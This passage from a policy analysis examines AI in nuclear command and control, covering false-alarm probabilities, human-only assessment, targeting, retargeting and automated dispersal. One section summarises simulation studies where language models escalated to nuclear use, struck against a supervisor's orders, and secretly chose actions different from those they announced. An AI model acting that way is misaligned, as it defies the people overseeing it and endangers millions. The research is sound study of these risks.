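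In all four cases, people checked the alarm against other evidence, such as a second sensor or a longer radar track. A calculation with invented numbers shows why such evidence can help. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in any given hour is 1 in 10 million, and a sensor catches 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm per million hours. Over a billion hours, there would be 100 attacks, of which the sensor would catch 99, and 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, would therefore signal a real attack. The share is low despite the sensor's accuracy because attacks are even rarer than false alarms.

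If a second sensor is equally accurate and its false alarms are fully independent of the first sensor's, both will give a false alarm in the same hour only once in a trillion hours. Together they would still detect 98 of the 100 attacks, so an alarm from both would make an attack nearly certain.

But suppose a tenth of the false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors, such as a fault in the software that processes their data. In a billion hours, there would be 100 shared false alarms and 98 attacks that both sensors detected. When both sensors raised an alarm, a real attack would be under way only about 50% of the time. The shared faults would remove most of the second sensor's value as confirmation, even though it is as accurate as before.

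A crisis changes the result by making an attack more likely before any alarm sounds.

| Invented chance of an attack in a given hour | One sensor gives an alarm | Both do, and a tenth of false alarms are shared | Both do, and they are fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 9% | 50% | 99.999% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50% | 91% | 99.9999% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 99% | Over 99.9999% |

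The first column is a political estimate that no sensor can supply. An officer might believe that a crisis has raised the chance of attack to 1 in 100,000 when it is still 1 in 10 million. With some shared false alarms, that officer would be 99% sure of an attack when the evidence supports only 50%. A crisis may also bring more exercises, test launches and interference with sensors. If attacks and false alarms both became a hundred times more likely, the chance that a single alarm was real would be no higher than in peacetime.

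The same numbers show why a silent sensor was so reassuring in 1979 and 1980. If one sensor gives an alarm and an independent one that should have detected the attack does not, the chance of a real attack falls from 9% to about 0.1%. But at the crisis estimate of 1 in 100,000, it falls only to about 9%, which a leader might find hard to dismiss. This supports political scientist Scott Sagan's point, summarized in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), that the US false alarms could have ended worse if they had come during serious tension with Moscow or during a Soviet missile test.

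An officer's judgement can be treated as another sensor. Suppose the officer confirms 99% of real attacks. If the officer also has separate information and rejects nine out of ten false alarms, the officer's confirmation raises the probability that an alarm from one sensor is a real attack from 9% to about 50%. If the officer sees only the program's output and rejects one false alarm in ten, confirmation raises it only to about 10%. A declaration therefore has to protect the independence of the officer's sources as well as the officer's role.

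The invented false-alarm rate is low. The United States held a threat assessment conference about once every five months in 1979 and 1980. If false alarms came that often and attacks still came once in 10 million hours, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. Those conferences were an intermediate stage, though, and none led to a missile attack conference with the president.

### The case for human-only assessment

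No state has data from a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train a warning program on test launches and simulations. The false data in the 1979 NORAD alarm came from a simulated attack, so a program trained on simulations would have been especially likely to mistake it for a real one. The training data might also have included nothing like the sunlit clouds that a Soviet warning system mistook for missile launches in 1983.

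A Federation of American Scientists workshop concluded that AI is riskiest where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and human oversight is less workable. Oddly, the workshop's summary lists early warning among the low-stakes uses, apparently because rule-based software there only merges data streams. Engineers cannot test whether a program would recognize a nuclear war the way they can test, every day, whether it merges data correctly.

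Spoofing is another reason to keep the judgement human. An opponent might feed false signals to the sensors, or tamper with the data a program learns from, which the workshop's participants considered a serious risk. An opponent could also exploit mistakes that learned systems make and people do not, which Amoroso and colleagues argue nobody can currently rule out in nuclear warning. A third country or a terrorist group could try to make one nuclear power believe that another had attacked it. An opponent planning a real attack might instead cause false alarms until officers stopped believing them.

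Spoofed data can fool people too, and officers who see nothing else have no special ability to detect it. Their advantage is that they can look for evidence the attacker did not plan for, such as by checking a second kind of sensor or calling the radar site.

Learned systems are opaque, but the older systems were not fully transparent either. According to the National Security Archive, the commander of NORAD acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure of 1979, and Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter that the circuit suspected in the June 1980 failure had not failed again in testing. But officers in 1980 could see from the numbers that something was wrong. A learned system that filled gaps and smoothed contradictions might have presented a more coherent picture of an attack, which would have been harder to reject.

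There is also a legal argument for having a named officer assess whether the state is under attack. A state that uses force because it sincerely but wrongly believes it is under attack raises the question of "putative" self-defence. Amoroso and colleagues note that legal scholars have paid little attention to this question and mostly discuss it in connection with cyberattacks. The officer's assessment would at least leave a record of why the state believed it was under attack, though it would not settle whether the mistake excused the response.

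### The case for more automation in assessment

The simplest argument against a broad human-only rule is that sensors produce far more data than people can examine. This is a persuasive reason to automate sorting the data, but a much weaker reason to automate the judgment of whether an attack is under way. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held about eight conferences a month on possible threats, which a staffed command post can manage. Today's number could be higher because there are many more objects in orbit. Even if there are many alarms, a state should improve its filters before it considers automating the judgment.

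A stronger objection to human-only assessment is that it may be too slow. There is time for a six-to-eight-minute assessment when missiles take half an hour to arrive, but it would use up about half the warning of an attack from a nearby submarine. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine data from different sensors faster, reduce false positives and speed up the confirmation of threats.

The 1979 timeline suggests where software could help without taking over the judgement. Officers noticed the mismatch between the display and the sensors in about a minute, then needed several more to reach a formal conclusion. A decision-support screen that placed each sensor's data next to the computer's analysis and marked the contradictions might have helped them reach that conclusion sooner.

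The value of speed in warning assessment depends on whether the state wants the option to launch under attack. A government prepared to wait for the first explosions gets confirmation that is very hard to fake, but it loses lives and perhaps weapons by waiting. Bruce Blair, the former missile launch officer, thought that adding launch under attack to US war plans in the late 1970s weakened safeguards such as confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened. A government that wants more time could therefore change its war plans instead of its software. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with such alternatives before adopting it.

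Better sorting could also reduce false alarms, but the gain depends on which ones it removes. With the invented peacetime numbers, halving one sensor's false alarms would raise the probability that its alarm is real from 9% to about 17%. Reducing the proportion of false alarms that two sensors share from a tenth to a hundredth would raise the probability that a double alarm is real from 50% to about 91%. Merging both sensors' data in one program may instead increase shared false alarms by adding a new fault that affects both.

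The best argument for automation is probably that it could catch attacks that people miss. An officer who has seen hundreds of harmless alarms may dismiss a real one, as Brown feared. But a state can let a program require an officer to look again, or bring in a second officer, without letting it decide that an attack is real.

On balance, the case for a human-only rule is strong for the function of telling national leaders that an attack is under way. In the known US cases, human assessment added a few minutes, and officers repeatedly rejected false data that automated equipment had put on their displays. The evidence is one-sided, since nobody knows how the same officers would have handled a real attack. It also comes mostly from rule-based systems with crude faults. But there is not yet a clear reason to replace human assessment with a learned system that nobody can test on a real attack.

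### How characterization shapes the response

A leader who has been correctly told that an attack is under way still lacks most of the information he or she needs. Robert Gates, who served on the National Security Council staff in the 1970s and later ran the CIA, recalled in a memoir that Odom once woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski wanted confirmation of the launch and the intended targets before he would call President Carter. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles, which meant an all-out attack. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The story, which the Archive links to the alarm of November 1979, is second-hand, but it shows that a senior official needed to know the intended targets as well as whether the alarm was real.

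The attacker's identity determines which war plan a leader consults. When a submarine launches a missile from the open ocean, the launch point does not show which country owns the submarine, and sensors may not be able to tell whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional. If software attributes the missile to Russia because Russian submarines are common in that area, the president may receive only options for striking Russia. A human would still decide whether to launch, but might attack the wrong country.

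The number of missiles detected affects whether a leader believes the launch is an accident, a limited strike or the start of a general war. One missile gives a government reason to telephone its rival and wait, while 200 suggest a deliberate attempt to disarm it. The predicted targets affect how quickly leaders think they must decide. If the missiles seem to be heading for the country's silos, leaders may feel that they must launch their own missiles before losing them. If the attack is aimed at a single naval base, most of the country's forces will still be available an hour later. A wrong prediction can therefore make leaders think they have less time than they do.

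A human-only rule is harder to apply to attack characterization than to warning assessment because much of characterization is calculation. No officer can work out the paths of 200 missiles by hand. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to help distinguish real warheads from decoys, which nobody could do from raw radar returns in the time available. A state that required people to do these calculations would get a worse answer or none.

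The calculations do not always identify the target or the attacker, however. In March 1980 the computed impact area included Oregon until the missiles came down, and a program required to name one target might have named the wrong one. Officers could leave the target undecided for five minutes. Naming the attacker often requires knowledge of politics, recent incidents and other countries' exercises, and there are very few past cases to learn from. It would therefore make sense for software to calculate tracks and impact areas and report the uncertainty in each, while an officer decides which attacker, scale and targets to report to the leadership. The officer must also be free to report that any of these is unknown.

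Hart and Goldwater recommended that the people who determine whether the country is under attack, and assess the nature of that attack, should not also be responsible for responding. Everyone they asked agreed, because the two tasks involve different considerations at a moment of great tension. The senators admitted, however, that the question had received little or no formal study. Their reasoning also applies to software. If one program characterizes the attack and prepares the response, a single error can affect both, and the two results will appear to support each other.

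### Filtering data and judging it

Every warning system filters data before a person sees them, so a human-only rule for assessment must define where filtering ends and judgement begins. If the rule treated all filtering as judgement, an officer would have to review every heat source the sensors detect. If it treated everything short of the final report as filtering, a program could produce the assessment and an officer would only have to read it out. The French, British and US formula doesn't set this boundary because it leaves the word "critical" undefined.

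A state could draw the line between software and human-only functions by whether a program's output leaves open the question of whether an attack is under way. The program could report "two objects, detected by satellite and radar, moving south at this speed", which is data, but not "two missiles attacking Seattle", which is a judgement about what the objects are and what they are for.

A display that shows a "97% chance of attack" is a harder case. The figure contains a political judgement that the officer cannot see, although it looks like a measurement and a government could call it data. As the table of invented numbers shows, the same alarm can mean a 9% or a 91% chance of attack, depending on how likely an attack was beforehand. To produce a percentage, somebody has to enter an estimate of that earlier likelihood into the program, or the program has to infer it from intelligence reports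 and news. A program could instead report how often the sensors produce such a reading when there is no attack, which is a fact about the equipment that the officer can combine with a separate estimate of the danger.

A declaration needs a separate rule for signals that automated filters discard. A person can still reject a signal that a filter passes on, but discarding a signal is in effect an automated decision that there is no attack. The declaration cannot forbid this, because filters have to discard almost everything. A state could limit filters to fixed criteria that officers have approved and engineers can inspect, and have staff regularly review a sample of the discarded signals. A learned filter would be harder to include under such a rule, because nobody could state its criteria in full.

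The boundary also has to account for automatic alerts like the one that left Petrov's bunker before he reached a conclusion. An automatic message to other duty officers saves time and gives more people a chance to spot an error. The same message is more dangerous if it goes straight to a head of state, who may have no way to check it. A declaration could allow software to notify warning staff but require an officer's assessment before the leadership hears that an attack is under way.

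The declaration should also cover the independence of the officer's sources. A state might promise that the officer will always be able to see each sensor's data separately from any combined analysis. Because an attacker may begin by destroying the radars or blinding the satellites, the state could not promise that two sensors will always confirm an attack. If every warning required confirmation from both radar and satellites, an opponent could block all warnings by disabling either one. The officer should be able to report an attack on the evidence of one sensor, provided that the leader is also told that nothing else has confirmed it and whether the other sensors are detecting nothing or have stopped working.

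## Target selection, retargeting and advice on options

Once leaders know that an attack is under way and who launched it, they choose a response from options that staff and software have prepared. A launch-only pledge covers only that choice, so a state could keep the pledge while a program picked the targets, changed them after people had approved them, or determined which options reached the leader.

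### Targeting in peacetime and in a crisis

In US peacetime planning, STRATCOM and the regional commands examine a target several times as they nominate, vet and select it. Vetting means checking that the intelligence about a site, such as an air base that hosts nuclear bombers, is sound. Planners then group the strikes on selected sites into options. According to Su and colleagues, the secretary of defense has to approve nuclear plans, which must also comply with international law. In India, a cabinet committee reviews the targeting strategy for a retaliatory attack long before a crisis.

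In peacetime, planners who doubt that a building is still a command post can ask for new satellite images and wait for them. In a crisis they have much less time, and parts of the plan become obsolete. Bombers leave the base that a missile was supposed to hit, or the leader asks for an option nobody has prepared, such as a strike on a single naval base. Staff then have to nominate and vet targets and match them to weapons in hours or minutes.

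The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review refers to "adaptive nuclear planning", and Saltini and colleagues describe how software could support it. Databases combine satellite images of fixed sites with reports from aircraft, drones and ground sensors that search for moving ones. A program ranks the targets by threat, importance and current position, and may recommend a different weapon for one of them. AI might also prepare the firing solution, the technical data a weapon needs to reach its target. Targeting officers review and approve the changes before anyone carries them out.

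Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that this account is partly inference, because much of the US system is classified. They also expect AI to matter less in targeting than in warning and decision support. But the order of steps they describe is important for a declaration. The priority list changes automatically when new data arrive, and people approve a targeting decision later. The officers would therefore start from a ranking that the program had already changed, and they would have less time than peacetime planners to ask why.

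### Three meanings of "target selection"

When a state promises to keep target selection human-only, "target selection" could mean listing the places that nuclear weapons might strike, matching weapons to those places, or the leader's choice among finished options. These meanings would restrict planning software to very different degrees.

| Meaning | What the rule would forbid | What software could still do |
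|---|---|---|
| The target list | Adding, removing or re-ranking targets without a person's approval | Find candidate sites and keep records up to date |
| Matching weapons to targets | Assigning weapons and aim points without a person's approval | Calculate range, timing and likely damage |
| The leader's choice among options | Choosing an option on the leader's behalf | Everything that goes into preparing the options |

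A rule about the target list has to address approval by category. Suppose a committee approves "mobile missile launchers" as targets and an image-recognition program then adds each vehicle it finds. The government could claim that people selected the targets, even though the program identified a particular truck in a particular village as a launcher. A useful rule would require a person to approve each entry. This would add little work in peacetime, when staff can take days to review a new site.

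Removals from the target list need approval too. If a program deletes a base because it looks empty, the weapon assigned to it becomes available for another target. The ranking of targets also matters, because it determines which places get hit when there are fewer weapons than targets.

Matching weapons to targets is harder to reserve for people because so much of it is calculation. Ten weapons can be paired with ten targets in 3,628,800 ways, and a real plan is much larger. If a declaration required people to work out the pairings without a program's proposals, they would probably produce a worse plan. But matching also involves judgement. A program instructed to maximize the chance of destroying a bunker might choose the largest warhead and explode it at ground level, which spreads far more fallout, even if a smaller one would have worked almost as well. People could set limits beforehand,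 for example on expected civilian deaths, let the program search within them, and approve the resulting assignments.

If target selection means only the leader's choice, declaring it human-only adds almost nothing to a promise about launch authorization, since a leader who authorizes an option also authorizes its targets. A government could adopt this meaning to make its list of human-only functions look longer. The leader would also have little control over individual targets. With 300 aim points and ten minutes, a president who did nothing else would have two seconds for each. In practice the president chooses between summaries, so any careful human judgement about individual targets has to happen earlier.

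Approval of the target list is the most useful function for a declaration to reserve for humans. The declaration should also reserve approval of the weapon matched to each target, because a person who approves a military site as a target has not necessarily approved every way of destroying it.

### When the target changes after approval

A declaration needs to list retargeting separately because the earlier approvals applied to the old target. Three hypothetical cases show how a leader could authorize one strike and then find that a different one was carried out.

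A nuclear option might send one missile to an air base. Satellite images then show that the bombers have moved to a civilian airport beside a city, and a program reassigns the missile to the airport. If staff tell the president about the change before the president approves the option, the president authorizes the strike that takes place. If the program makes the change after approval, or if the briefing still shows the old base, the missile hits a place the president never considered. A launch crew that checks only whether the order is genuine would not notice the change.

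A state could prevent this by tying each authorization to a fixed version of the option, so that any new target would need new approval. Some missiles might then stay unused, or hit empty runways, while officers tried to reach the president. This drawback is small when a president has hours to decide, but in a launch under attack there may be no time to consult the president again. Officers would then have to carry out the approved version or leave out the missile that needed a new target.

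In the second case, an enemy attack destroys part of the force before it can retaliate. Suppose the approved option assigned one missile each to 70 military bases and 30 command posts, and only 60 of the 100 missiles survive. A program assigns the surviving missiles to the 60 highest-ranked targets. If those include all 30 command posts, command posts make up half of the targets instead of 30%.

A strike that the leader understood as mainly an attack on enemy forces is now aimed equally at the enemy's ability to command those forces. The enemy's leaders might conclude that it was an attempt to kill them. A government could still say that the leader's decision stood, because every target was on the approved list. The program could also rebuild the plan needlessly if it wrongly recorded missiles as destroyed.

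If an attack has destroyed some of a state's weapons, requiring the leader's fresh approval to retarget the rest might block retaliation, because the attack could also have killed the leader or cut communications. A better rule would have the leader approve in advance the order in which targets are dropped, and have an officer confirm the losses before the new plan takes effect. Software could then calculate the new assignments without adding targets or changing that order. If the surviving weapons were much more powerful than the lost ones, an officer would also have to approve the substitution.

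In the third case, a program tracks a mobile missile launcher and passes its location to a weapon. A launcher driving at 60 km an hour covers 30 km during the half-hour flight of a long-range missile, so it may be far from the coordinates a person approved by the time the missile arrives. The attacker has to strike a wide area, get a weapon there much faster, or use one that can receive new coordinates in flight.

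Suppose the program follows the launcher under a bridge, loses it for four minutes and then picks up a similar truck. The leader's order to destroy the launcher has not changed, but the weapon goes to a fuel truck in a town. This mismatch would be the hardest of the three to catch, because nobody has knowingly changed the target. Saltini and colleagues describe shipboard networks that can send new targeting data straight to the relevant systems without the crew transferring it by hand. They present this as a way to cut delay and human error, but it could also remove a chance for someone to notice that the target is wrong.

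A declaration could let software update the position of a vehicle that a person has identified, within an area that a person has approved. If the software lost track of the vehicle, a person would have to identify it again before anyone launched a weapon at it. If the software lost track after the launch of a weapon that accepts updates in flight, a person would have to identify the vehicle again or the weapon would have to abandon the attack.

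Tracking would still cause fear under this rule. Su and colleagues cite a 2018 Tsinghua University study reporting that China and Russia increasingly worried that mature tracking technology would threaten their ability to retaliate. Shanahan argues that a state that loses confidence in its mobile launchers or submarines may have more reason to strike first. A rival's promise to keep target selection human-only offers limited reassurance, because machines could still collect the data needed to attack those launchers and submarines.

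A state may also attack a launcher with a conventional weapon, which a declaration about nuclear targeting doesn't cover. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan. According to Su and colleagues, the missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition, and one strike was aimed at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

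### Software that drafts or ranks options

Even if people approve every target, software can influence the decision by preparing the leader's options. Suppose a program evaluates 40 possible responses to an attack and sends three to the president. The president chooses one, so a human makes the launch decision, but the president never sees the 37 responses that the program filtered out.

A program can also influence the choice by how it orders and describes the options and by the estimates it attaches to each. If it lists a limited nuclear strike first, with a 70% chance of ending the war, a president with a few minutes to decide may not ask where the figure came from. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to recommend courses of action within moments while commanders keep the final decision. Su and colleagues warn that automation bias could lead commanders to mistake a program's suggestions for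 their own judgement.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that leave out more creative solutions. He considers the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. A commander choosing from a menu of three nuclear strikes would satisfy that principle even if the best response was to telephone the other government and wait.

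Human staff also leave options out, and they have their own biases, as well as careers to protect. Presidents have always depended on lists of options that somebody else prepared. Software might add to those lists, for example by drafting non-nuclear responses that a tired planning team had overlooked. The main advantage of human staff is that a president can ask them what they rejected and why, and can ask a second adviser who reached a different view independently. If several commands use the same model, their agreement may only reflect a shared error.

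Shanahan wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options. This would help planners in peacetime, but a president could do little with a "drafted with AI" label during a missile attack. Making a named officer responsible for every option, and requiring that the options always include one that uses no nuclear weapons, would be more useful. A state could also forbid software to rank the options, although the order in which they are listed would still have some effect on the president's choice.

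### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) started the research into how language models behave in invented nuclear crises. In each simulation, one model ran all eight fictional nations. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the extra training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm.

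Each simulation covered 14 days, one per turn, and started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. In every turn, the nations chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear attack, and another model then summarized the consequences. All five models escalated in some form, sometimes suddenly. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones in these simulations. It also summarizes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which found catastrophic behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and found that better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

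*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

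In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning it launched nuclear strikes short of all-out war. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack, or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
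| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes all-out wars that no model chose. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to imitate accidents and unauthorized acts. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen extreme but lower levels. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The figures for lower levels may therefore include some accidents too.

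No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or surrender. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of all actions. Deadlines also seemed to matter a great deal. In games without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of the games. Payne points out that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

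Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing advice in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by asking models to recommend a course of action to a state. The work comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and Scale AI, which Rivera and colleagues list among developers of military decision systems for the US government.

Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country received the advice and adding sentences about the danger it faced. They gave each prompt to eight US and Chinese models, five times per model, and collected about 380,000 responses. Each escalation prompt offered five answers in random order: no escalation, threatening conventional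 force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their escalation responses. ERNIE had the lowest rate and GLM the highest, and both are Chinese models. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats. Nuclear use was recommended in less than 2% of each model's responses, and never by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

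Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of these prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

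### From simulated leaders to real advice

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, yet Payne's figure for nuclear use is 95% and the benchmark's is under 2%. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns, or about 32 decisions by the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about half of the games would include it. Payne's games also had an opponent, a winner and a loser, and occasional accidents, while the benchmark posed single questions with nothing to win. Neither percentage estimates how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

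The studies also left out the person who would receive the advice. Rivera and colleagues distinguish models that advise humans from models that act on their own, and they tested only the second kind. Payne's models played the leaders. In the benchmark, models made recommendations, but nobody had to decide what to do with them. A president might reject an aggressive recommendation or accept a cautious one that was wrong. The results therefore cannot show whether advice from such models would make nuclear use more likely.

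It is also hard to say whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. They and Payne both cite a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, but that exercise had no nuclear options. Payne gave his models fictional leaders to play, one of whom he described as unpredictable, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not return. People given those instructions might also have escalated.

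The experiments are more useful as evidence of particular ways advice could go wrong, the clearest of which is instability. If a staff officer asks a model once and forwards the answer, chance may determine whether the president sees a recommendation to threaten nuclear use. An officer who already favours a threat could keep asking until the model suggested one. Staff could reduce this problem by asking the same question many times and reporting how often each answer appeared, though the model may still give bad advice consistently.

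A president who saw only a model's description of an option on a menu might underestimate its risks. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign and described it as "a controlled but decisive matching move". The simulation then turned that choice into all-out war by accident. Predictions could mislead in a similar way. Gemini noted that an opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but wrongly predicted that the opponent would only make another threat, and lost the game.

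The differences between countries could affect advice even if a government never asked a model what it should do. US planners might ask a model how North Korea would respond to a conventional strike. A model that often recommends nuclear threats when it advises North Korea might also predict them too readily, which could persuade the planners to prepare for nuclear war. The benchmark cannot show whether this tendency is an error, because some states do have policies of threatening early nuclear use.

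Software that forces a model to pick from a list of options might keep it from making a more careful proposal. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the listed options and write their own, which they did in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Across the whole follow-up, reviewers could match most of the models' alternatives to a listed option. The models often combined options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

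These findings apply to particular versions of the models, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 are now several generations old. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, which could make it behave better or worse. To learn how such a system affects decisions, researchers would have to give officers the same simulated crisis with options drafted by a model, by human staff or by both. Researchers could then compare what the officers chose and how often the officers asked for an option they had not been given.

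## Force dispersal and alert levels

Force dispersal can begin before leaders have chosen any response to a warning. A program monitoring a rival's bases could estimate that an attack had become more likely and order bombers into the air. This would not break a pledge that reserves only launch decisions for humans, because nobody would have decided to use a weapon.

Dispersal usually accompanies a higher alert level, at which forces could launch sooner after receiving an order. But a state can also raise its alert level without dispersing anything. For example, bomber crews can start their engines while still at their base, and technicians can join warheads to missiles inside a closed building. A declaration that named only "dispersal" would cover neither step.

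### What each force does, and how to undo it

In the 1950s the US Air Force feared that an attack would destroy its bombers on the ground before anyone could decide how to respond. *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (1958) describes a solution called "Fail Safe". Crews would take off on warning and fly along their attack route to a set point, where they would turn back unless they had received a coded "go" message. According to the National Security Archive, President Eisenhower approved a system of this kind, known as Positive Control, the same year.

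Under this procedure, bombers return home if the radio fails. A lost message could therefore weaken US retaliation but could not start a war. In the Air Force's tests, the "go" message reached 95% of the aircraft, so about one in twenty would have turned back even in a real war. A crew that received the message still had to check it with its base, according to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*. An uncrewed bomber could follow the same procedure only if its software could not keep it flying toward the target without that message.

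Much less is public about the other forces, but the basic steps can be inferred from how the weapons work. A missile submarine has to take on crew and supplies, leave port and dive. It can receive an order to return, but it avoids transmitting, so headquarters may not know for some time whether it has obeyed. A mobile launcher drives from its garrison to a forest, tunnel or other hiding place. If a state keeps warheads separate from missiles, technicians have to collect the warheads from a guarded store and attach them.

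The times in the table are rough estimates, not published figures.

| Step | How a state undoes it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber crews start their engines | Orders them to shut down | Minutes |
| Bombers take off | Recalls them, or sends no "go" message | Hours |
| Mobile launchers leave garrison | Orders them back | Hours |
| Technicians join warheads to missiles | Sends technicians to remove them | Hours or longer |
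| Submarines leave port | Orders them back and waits | Days |

Sealed canisters, the tubes in which some missiles are stored, transported and launched, can remove one of these steps. Su and colleagues report that India has put its Agni missiles in canisters, which allows it to join warheads to missiles on mobile launchers in advance. Some analysts consider this part of an effort to be able to launch on warning, despite India's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

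When warheads are stored apart from their missiles, people have to open the store, transport the warhead and attach it to the missile. Each of them learns about the order and has a chance to question it. If the warhead is already on the missile in its canister, the crew only has to drive out and wait for a launch order. In that case, software that sent the launcher out would be moving a complete nuclear weapon.

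A crew in the field probably could not remove the warhead from a missile in a canister, so the state could bring the launcher home but could not quickly make the missile less ready. Canisters also make it harder for a rival to judge how ready a missile is. A satellite might photograph a convoy leaving a warhead store, but it cannot see inside a sealed tube. Canisters would allow India to store missiles with their warheads attached, but they don't prove that it does.

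### The argument for leaving dispersal off the list

The argument assumes that dispersal kills no one. The order itself does not, but moving nuclear weapons causes accidents. Crashes of nuclear-armed B-52 bombers in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 killed eight airmen and scattered plutonium. Requiring a human order would not have made those flights safer, so the accidents are a reason to disperse less often but have little bearing on who should give the order.

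The next premise is that a state can undo dispersal. The Air Force relied on this in 1958 when it said that bombers, unlike missiles, could turn back, and that launching them on a false alarm would not carry "the slightest risk". That claim is too strong even for bombers, because it ignores accidents and how the Soviet Union might react when it saw them coming. The premise is weaker still for submarines, which take days to return, and for warheads sealed in canisters.

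The last premise is that forces able to survive an attack reduce the pressure to launch early. Aircraft on the ground have only a few minutes to escape. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told President Carter that the United States had ended its continuous airborne alert because warning had become good enough to get bombers off the ground in time. The drawback was that the bombers' alert status had to rise on any missile warning, even one that later proved unlikely to be real.

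This is a good argument for dispersing quickly, but it does not show that software should give the order. In June 1980, an officer at Strategic Air Command (SAC) alerted the bomber crews in less than two minutes. Automating the order would have saved at most two minutes. Two minutes could matter if a missile from a nearby submarine took 15 minutes to arrive, but not in a crisis that develops over days.

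Dispersal also reduces the pressure on a state's own leaders only once it is complete. Until then, it may increase the pressure on the rival, which can see that it will soon lose its chance to destroy the launchers in their garrisons.

### The argument for listing it

The same movement can protect a force from attack or prepare it to attack, and a rival cannot easily tell which. In autumn 1958, a US test called "Head Start" kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air continuously on a route over Canada and Greenland. The National Security Archive notes that an airborne alert also suited a pre-emptive attack, because the bombers were already closer to their targets. US war plans approved in 1960 included pre-emptive options, so a Soviet officer could reasonably have seen the bombers as a possible first strike.

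The Soviet government had already objected to such flights. The record of the UN Security Council's *817th Meeting* (1958) lists its complaint about US aircraft flying towards Soviet frontiers with atomic and hydrogen bombs. Moscow also had propaganda reasons to complain, so the complaint is only modest evidence of what Soviet commanders believed.

If software orders dispersal on both sides, each program may respond to movements the other ordered. In an invented example, countries A and B each have 100 mobile launchers and a program that counts the other's launchers in satellite images. Each program can order its own country's launchers out without a commander's approval. It is set to keep six launchers out for every five the other country has out, rounded up, and each response takes ten minutes.

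The exchange begins when B sends out ten launchers for a routine exercise. B has announced the exercise, but nobody has entered the announcement into A's program. The program responds by sending out 12 launchers. B's program detects the 12 launchers, calculates that B needs 15 and sends out five more. A's program then raises A's total to 18.

| Minutes since the exercise began | A's launchers out | B's launchers out |
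|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 20 | 12 | 15 |
| 30 | 18 | 15 |
| 60 | 27 | 33 |
| 90 | 58 | 48 |
| 120 | 84 | 100 |
| 130 | 100 | 100 |

After an hour, an aide wakes A's leader with an accurate report that B has moved a third of its launchers. B's leader hears that A has moved more than a quarter. Each leader is likely to assume that the other ordered the moves, although the only human decision so far was to hold an exercise. If both leaders leave the programs running while they consult advisers for the next 70 minutes, every launcher on both sides will be dispersed.

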